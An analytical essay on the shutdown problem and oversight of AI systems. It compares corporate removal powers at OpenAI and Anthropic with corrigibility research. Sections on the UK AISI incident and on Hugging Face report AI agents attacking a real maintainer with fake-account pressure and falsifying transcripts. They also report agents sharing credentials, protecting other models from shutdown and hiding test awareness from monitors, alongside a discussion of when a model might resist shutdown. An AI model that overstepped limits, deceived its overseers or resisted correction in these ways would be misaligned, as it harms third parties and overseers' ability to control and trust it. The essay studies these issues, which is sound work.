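An agent can fail this condition without objecting to shutdown. Suppose an agent designed for utility indifference is building a successor to do work the agent values at 10. Giving the successor a working shutdown button would take effort worth 0.1.

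| Successor | Value if nobody orders a shutdown | Value if somebody does, including compensation |
|---|---|---|
| With a button | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Without a button | 10 | 10 |

The agent leaves the button out to save 0.1, for the same reason it wrote careless software for the construction machinery. It treats the button only as something to save on, as an agency with a shrinking budget treated its safety staff.

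Developers could get the agent to include the button by adding a reward of, say, 1 for doing so. But if a later successor could do work worth 1,000 and the button slowed it down by 1 per cent, the button would reduce the value of that work by 10, which is more than the reward, and the agent would leave it out again. A fixed reward for safety loses its effect as the work becomes more valuable. Nayebi's ranked duties would avoid this, provided that the duty to keep the off switch working also covered the switches of any systems the agent built.

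### AI systems that help build AI systems

AI models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so this condition already matters. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues note in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) that Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to help develop later ones. The code they write can include the tests and monitors people rely on to oversee the next model. A fault in one model may then affect both its successor and the tools meant to reveal the fault.

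Even a small risk of losing oversight with each new model would add up over generations. If each model had a 95 per cent chance of passing on working oversight to the next, the chance of oversight surviving ten generations would be about 60 per cent. If developers found and repaired nine out of ten failures before moving on, that chance would rise to about 95 per cent. This assumes they could still recognise the failures, which would be harder if an earlier model had helped to write the tests.

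Training data may not need to be malicious to make a model misaligned. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Afterwards, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of their coherent answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. An earlier study found comparable rates after training on openly malicious data. The experiment cannot show whether the models had picked up a bad character, lost some of their safety training or simply become less capable. In any of these cases, a developer who screened the data for harmful content would find nothing to remove.

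Models can also help with repairs. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had found training methods that reduced several kinds of misbehaviour in other models. It called the results early positive signals, but it had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and its tests only approximate real-world behaviour. A developer that applied such a fix and then kept training the model could lose the improvement without noticing, as NASA lost its reforms.

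Checking each new model before release is a partial safeguard. Treutlein and colleagues gave five models to a human auditor working with an automated auditing agent. Training had made three of them sabotage Anthropic, and the other two were harmless. The auditor classified all five correctly. But none of the three had learned to hide what it was doing, so the test gives little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that behaves well until the audit is over.

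## Removal powers used wrongly or by the wrong people

A removal power can do harm even when it works, because the people who hold it may be mistaken or dishonest. Writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter make this argument about companies' "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a social purpose but do not answer to them. Critics usually complain that such guardians give in to profit, but Fried and Reiter think they can also defeat their own purpose by doing too much.

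### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. It agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled disagreements in private. In July 2021, the directors publicly announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They said that sales in the occupied Palestinian territories were inconsistent with the company's values.

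Opponents of the decision organised boycotts, several US states sold their investments in Unilever, and the directors and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently, so the attempt to end the sales had the opposite effect. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025, so the directors can no longer impose losses on it.

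Fried and Reiter add that Unilever's chief executive resigned and that the company lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth. The ice-cream dispute may not explain all of this. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 because investors disliked its £50 billion bid for a consumer health business.

The directors got the opposite of what they wanted because Unilever could override them in practice. They had enough power to start a dispute but couldn't enforce their decision, which would have ended the sales. So the case supports two opposite remedies, giving guardians less power or giving them power that others can't override.

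Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors made the same mistake when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The dismissal nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left to start competing companies, so OpenAI may have ended up less safe.

This comparison is weaker. It assumes that safety worries contributed to the dismissal, but the law firm that investigated attributed it to a breakdown of trust. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have become if the directors had not dismissed Altman. Fried and Reiter also have only three companies to compare, and the third, Anthropic, had not had a crisis of this kind.

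### A restraint that investors can cancel

Anthropic gives the power to choose most of its directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Fried and Reiter, its designers also installed a "kill switch" that would let a large enough majority of stockholders end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter expect the switch to discourage the trustees from making reckless decisions, and predict that any company installing guardians in future will include a similar one.

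AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the safety practices of AI companies, criticized the same arrangement as a weakness because Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

Suppose the trustees' directors want to block a release, and blocking it would lower the company's value by 50. If their fears are groundless, the block costs investors 50. If the release would do 500 of damage to the public, with investors bearing 10 of it, the block still costs investors a net 40. They therefore have reason to cancel the block in both cases. Investors who hold a kill switch have reason to use it according to their own losses, which are a poor guide to whether a stop was right. Requiring a large majority helps only when investors disagree among themselves.

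### Who can remove whom at OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the business. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director. Its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

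Ordinarily, though, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are less closely tied to the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

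The Foundation's formal powers are now more explicit than those of the board that dismissed Altman. But that board already had the legal power it needed, and it still gave way to its staff and to Microsoft. The new structure does not make the staff or Microsoft easier to replace. It also may not last. An interviewee in Fortune (2026), discussing Fried and Reiter's paper, said that if the agreement made a stock market listing difficult, it would not be surprising for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to change it.

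Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its November 2026 share listing, describes a special share that lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints and removes the company's directors | The Foundation, for every seat | The Trust for four of seven seats; the founders' share decides the other three |
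| Chooses those guardians | The Foundation's directors | The trustees |
| Can overrule the guardians | No investor | Founders and employees together, on one reading of the filing |
| Can halt a release | The Foundation's safety committee, as well as management | The prospectus has no explicit rule, according to a law professor Stokel-Walker interviewed |

The stockholders' kill switch for the Trust is harder to trace. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a supermajority of stockholders as a check on the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. But in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post written just before the filing, loops (2026) found no rule in the company's charter that let stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that the rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

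The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the Trust. Ordinary shareholders can hold at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so if the rule counts votes in the usual way, they cannot reach a supermajority without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees have special shares that vote only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that these shares would break ties on some issues.

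If that reading is right, Fried and Reiter's argument no longer applies to Anthropic, because outside investors cannot dismiss the guardians on their own. AI Lab Watch's objection still applies, but in a different form. The founders include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, both of whom a board is supposed to oversee. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back, but a similar alliance of leaders and staff at Anthropic could use its votes.

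The founders' share has no fixed expiry date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote it, so with three left, two people could cast 50.1 per cent of the votes. If the founders cannot agree, the share is voted in line with the ordinary shares. The founders now own roughly a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figures, and have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings. Giving those shares away would widen the gap between votes and ownership that Bebchuk and Kastiel warn about, although founders willing to do so may care less about profit.

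The Trust's share has no expiry date, but the Trust can still lose its board majority. In early October one of its four board seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so to stop a release they would have to persuade their directors or replace them.

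### When an obedient robot does worse

Directors who misuse their powers resemble the fallible human in the off-switch game. A robot may do better by not deferring to such a human. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues studied a robot that receives many orders and learns from them what the human wants. They proved that if the human's orders sometimes don't serve her own preferences, a robot that acts on its estimate of those preferences can do better than one that carries out every order literally.

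Suppose a passenger tells her driverless car each morning to take either the coast road or the motorway. The same road is always better for her, but she names the wrong one a fifth of the time, so a car that always obeys takes the better road on 80 per cent of mornings. Each order multiplies the odds in favour of the road she names by four. If she has named the coast road four times and then names the motorway, the odds are 64 to 1 that the coast road is better, so the car should ignore the fifth order.

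This depends on the car's model including what might matter to her. Suppose the designers left out her son, and the motorway is better on the three mornings in ten when she takes him to school. A car that always takes the coast road is then right on 70 per cent of mornings, while the obedient car is still right on 80 per cent.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern. Robots whose models lacked a feature the human cared about disobeyed too readily and did worse, whereas irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient. A robot may be able to detect that its model is missing something. The car's model predicts that it will hear "motorway" on 20 per cent of mornings, but it will hear it on 38 per cent. That gap should lead the car to treat its model as unreliable and go back to obeying. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

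An official who ignores her minister's instructions because she thinks she knows what he really wants takes the same risk. She may be right for years, then get it wrong when he has a reason she doesn't know about.

### Agents that bring about their own shutdown

An agent can also misuse an off-switch by getting somebody to press it. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem forbids this, but Thorstad's allows it.

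Both are right about different cases. Suppose a system that controls a city's water supply discovers a fault in its own software, and its operators will almost certainly switch it off if it reports the fault. A strict reading of Thornley's rule would count against reporting it, though Soares and colleagues' ban on deception would count against hiding it. Suppose instead that the system wants to be switched off and contaminates the water until somebody does so. Thorstad's conditions don't prohibit this, so a designer who adopted them would need a separate rule against doing harm.

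Thornley could answer that the first system isn't trying to cause a shutdown, because it reports the fault out of honesty and the shutdown is a side effect. This saves his rule, but operators would then have to know the system's motive to apply it. They could more easily check whether the fault is real and whether the system created it.

### Whose request counts

Thorstad also replaces the shutdown button in Thornley's version with a shutdown request. A button works the same way whoever presses it, but a request can come from someone who isn't entitled to make it. Neither Thornley's conditions nor Thorstad's specify who is entitled.

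A digital signature solves part of the problem. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, several models stopped in response to requests planted in files, and a signature gave them a way to recognise their real operator. But a signature shows only who holds the key. Over five days in November 2023, OpenAI had three chief executives, and its staff demanded that the directors resign. If those executives and directors had sent an AI system conflicting signed orders, it could have verified every signature and still had no way to determine which order to follow.

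Giving keys to several people can help guard against misuse. Suppose three people each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a stop and a 10 per cent chance of failing to order a needed one, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Keys needed for a stop | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of missing a needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

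The right choice depends on which mistake does more damage. If stopping for an hour does little harm, any one person should be able to order it. A longer shutdown of a hospital's systems might require two. The figures are too optimistic if one founder chose all three people, or if the same false story could persuade all three.

Institutions often comply with a doubtful order first and contest it afterwards. Anthropic did this with the US government's order of June 2026, withdrawing two models while disputing the grounds. Complying first makes sense when a later ruling can undo most of the harm, as it usually can after a temporary shutdown. A wrongful order to attack somebody is different because an appeal can't reverse deaths.

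### Orders that soldiers refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that obedient AI could remove an old protection against tyranny. Anyone seizing power illegally has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running, and these people can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag lawmakers out and had not obeyed. Within hours, the lawmakers voted to lift martial law.

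If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly deploy military systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, which would survive as later models helped train their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

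Replacing many officials with copies of one AI model also changes a coup's chance of success. If a coup needs twenty officials and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty obey is about 12 per cent. If twenty copies of one model replace them, the copies may all decide alike, which would put the chance close to 90 per cent. This uniformity could also make AI a stronger check than people, because a model that reliably refused would refuse in every copy, and nobody could bribe or frighten the copies one at a time, as they could with officials.

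Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to let outsiders inspect the models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to require military AI systems to obey the law, and to avoid giving any one person control of all those systems. At least the inspections involve no trade-off with corrigibility, since rightful overseers cannot correct a system that is secretly loyal to someone else.

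### Refusing an order and resisting shutdown

Anthropic tries to keep both protections in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic gives the order. But it also asks Claude, for now, to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight. Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage work or escape to prevent its shutdown or retraining. If somebody steals the model, or if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but still not resist being shut down.

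Anthropic's main reason for asking a model not to resist shutdown is that training is unreliable. A model may have bad values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people cannot yet check its motives well enough to trust it to decide when to resist.

Some invented figures show why this is a strong argument against resisting shutdown. Suppose one shutdown order in 1,000 is illegitimate, and a model recognises 95 per cent of the illegitimate orders but wrongly suspects 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would resist 95 illegitimate ones and 1,998 legitimate ones. Resistance would be worthwhile only if the average good done by blocking an illegitimate shutdown were at least 21 times the average harm done by blocking a legitimate one.

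Helping to defeat a coup might well be worth that much. But an attacker who wanted a dangerous system to escape would then only have to convince it that its developers were criminals.

The same model would make just as many mistakes if it refused suspicious orders to *act*, but those mistakes would usually matter less. If a model wrongly refuses a task, the work goes undone until someone else does it, and its overseers can still retrain or replace the model. But they may lose the ability to fix anything else wrong with it if it wrongly resists shutdown. Similarly, a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and still let his superiors take his rifle.

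If a model refused to help with a coup but accepted all retraining, the plotters could retrain it until it obeyed. The refusal would then only delay them. That might be enough if retraining took months and involved many engineers who could object, but not if a few people could do it in an afternoon. The plotters might also want to shut some systems down, such as those a parliament relied on to communicate. Accepting that order would help them as much as obeying an order to attack.

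The constitution also gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when Claude's principals disagree about safety. The stated reason is that the company is legally responsible for Claude, not that it is especially wise. A model that follows the constitution therefore depends on the company's rules about who may decide. If Anthropic's founders and employees lawfully overruled the Trust, Claude would have to treat the result as official unless it amounted to extreme misconduct, and even then Claude could only stop helping.

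## How AI systems differ from human office-holders

Most of the evidence on why corrections fail comes from people, who differ from AI systems in ways that could make the comparison misleading. Researchers argued about this comparison in 2019 and 2020, after Paul Christiano predicted that people might gradually lose control of society to AI. He expected AI systems to become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, such as profits or reported crime, and he expected some to start seeking influence.

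The economist Robin Hanson thought this conflicted with decades of research on principals and agents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) explained that an agent can earn extra rewards, called *agency rents*, when its principal can't see everything it knows and does. He thought it plausible that the principal's losses to these rents grow in proportion to the value of the work. A principal who gets twice as much from an abler agent would then lose about twice as much to it and still come out ahead. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and in their models the losses are modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off.

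Stuart Armstrong, whose work on indifference came up earlier, replied with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, who probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Advisers have deposed plenty of adults too, so these examples prove little without evidence that children lose their thrones more often. Armstrong's main point, which doesn't depend on these cases, is that economists mostly study agents whom courts or rivals can punish, so their findings give little reassurance about an agent that nobody can punish.

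In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the research for models that would settle the question. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that a small change in a model's assumptions could reverse its conclusion. They noted that most models assume somebody can enforce the contract, but this worried them less because they expected people to stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. That seems too hopeful for a company that can no longer do the work without its AI agents.

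Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Suppose an ordinary agent produces work worth 100, of which the principal loses 10 through poor oversight. An abler agent produces 200 and she loses 20, as Hanson would expect, so she keeps 180 instead of 90. But the abler agent might find an action she never thought to forbid, which would leave her with −1,000. She is better off with the abler agent only if the chance of this is below about 7.6 per cent. Research on agency rents can help estimate the loss of 20, but not the chance of the unforeseen action.

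This research neither predicts disaster from more capable agents nor rules it out. Carlier and Davidson added that Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents and later use them to gain control, a possibility the models don't cover.

### Replaying a decision

Investigators can come close to rerunning an AI system's decision with different information to see whether the outcome changes. After the *Challenger* disaster, investigators could question Thiokol's managers, but they could not repeat the teleconference with a better chart to see whether the managers would still approve the launch.

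In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated computer network. It had left internet access on and switched some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

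In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The institute's researchers then replayed the decision from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited this summary and let Mythos 5 continue, using a simulator with no internet connection to supply the responses. They made as many as 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

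After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The replay makes it unlikely that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information. In that respect, Mythos 5 resembled the staff at Credit Suisse more than the SEC's examiners. An explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence, as clear instructions did in most of the shutdown experiments, but people can write a prohibition only if they foresee the danger.

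Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One of the most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many real projects do. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was artificial. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, but they didn't have enough detail about Mythos 5's training to confirm this.

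Replaying a model's decision is less informative if the model recognises the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators also need access to the model. METR (an AI evaluation organisation) and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Developers can replay decisions today, but only if they keep the model and its records available.

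### Retraining

A board can dismiss a chief executive or change her pay, but it can't alter her goals. A developer can try to alter a model's goals, and can apply a successful change to every copy it controls. It is harder to tell whether the change has worked. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

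| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
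| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same attitude might get past the obstacles.

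Retraining could also give an agent a stronger reason to resist than dismissal gives a person. A dismissed executive keeps her aims and can pursue them at another company, but a retrained model may lose its aims. This matters only for a system with lasting goals of its own, and there is little evidence that current models have such goals.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A developer can record the numbers inside a model as it works and try to interpret them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one model to turn these numbers into a written description and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured a good deal of the information. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude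 Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported the finding.

Nobody can examine a chief executive's unspoken beliefs this way. But a description can mislead its reader even if it allows a good reconstruction, because the training doesn't directly reward accuracy or clarity. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, already uses such tools in its monitors. In December 2026 the team said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

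Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but it may be getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor that reviewed transcripts would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model had justified it.

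Developers can still search far more records than the lawyers who investigated Altman's dismissal could. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. That review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out some of the relevant records.

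These searches have weaknesses too. Claude was reviewing other Claude models' conduct, so it may have shared their blind spots. Agents can also tamper with the records. Henry quotes METR's finding that agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

### No legal rights, salary or allies

A chief executive may have a contract, shares and the right to sue, and a founder may have enough votes to choose her own overseers. Current AI systems have none of these. OpenAI's directors drew criticism for dismissing Altman without giving him a chance to respond. But a developer doesn't owe an AI system a hearing, so the developer can pause the system first and investigate afterwards. Legislators or companies could change this by giving AI systems rights or letting them own property. Hanson notes that AI systems that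 are paid might be able to save their earnings and eventually control most capital.

A model also starts without allies, but it can acquire them. GPT-4o's users brought it back without any plan on its part, and models sometimes protect other models from shutdown. In another run of the AISI test, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details for its own account so that other agents on the same test could use them. It later left them written instructions on how to coordinate, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agents were trying to complete a challenge, not to avoid removal. But Hanson lists easy coordination among the things that make agents harder to manage, and copies of a model can already coordinate.

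### Copies and shared faults

A board can watch its chief executive make a particular decision only once, whereas a developer can give the same decision to many copies of a model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs in the AISI test. Assuming the runs were independent, a tester would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing no such action in five runs, and a less than 1 per cent chance in twenty.

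Copying also multiplies the harm from a fault that testers miss. A person who makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 10,000 and completes 250 tasks a year will make one such mistake every forty years on average. A model with the same error rate that completes a million tasks a day will make a hundred such mistakes a day. The developer is likely to notice the problem much sooner and can at once correct all the copies it runs, whereas dismissing one careless employee does nothing about the others. But by then the model will already have made many of these mistakes.

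Companies already run many copies of the same model, so shared faults are a present danger. Some copies also can't be corrected, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. A company that dismisses an executive doesn't face this problem, since she has no copies working elsewhere.

### Speed

Credit Suisse's oversight committee took almost six months to return to Archegos after first discussing it. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get its code into an open-source project. A committee that met once a month would have been too slow to help, but UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

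In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said that the monitoring system it now uses, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in. In both cases people could have acted in time if they had known what was happening. Some harm already happens too fast for people to stop, since an agent can delete a database in seconds. Long attacks that finish before an on-call team can respond are still mostly a concern about future systems.

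### Leaders who need not retire

Human rulers and founders eventually die or retire, even when nobody can remove them. Their successors often have different aims, which gives an institution another chance to correct itself. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could make this turnover unnecessary. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

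An institution run by AI systems could store its founders' values digitally and correct copying errors, so that the values survived almost indefinitely. It would also need to stop the systems from changing as they learned. It could reset them often to a state that people have tested thoroughly, or consult an original version whenever a new or important question arises. It could also let many copies vote, which would cancel out random changes but not a fault they all shared.

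*AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The claim is that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. It also depends on somebody finding a reliable way to give AI systems the intended values, which nobody has done yet.

Developers currently replace AI systems quickly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o less than two years after releasing it, and Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about six months. Few chief executives leave so quickly. But developers replace models mainly because better ones are available, so turnover could slow if progress slows. A new model may also inherit faults from an older one that helped to build it.

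An AI system could keep a ruler's wishes in force after the ruler's death if its goal were always to do what a particular group of people would have wanted, which is one of the goals *AGI and Lock-in* considers. The same methods could preserve democratic decision-making or a ban on certain weapons. Resetting a system is useful to whoever controls the reset. A developer could do it to remove a fault, and a regime could do it whenever its AI officials began to doubt the regime's principles.
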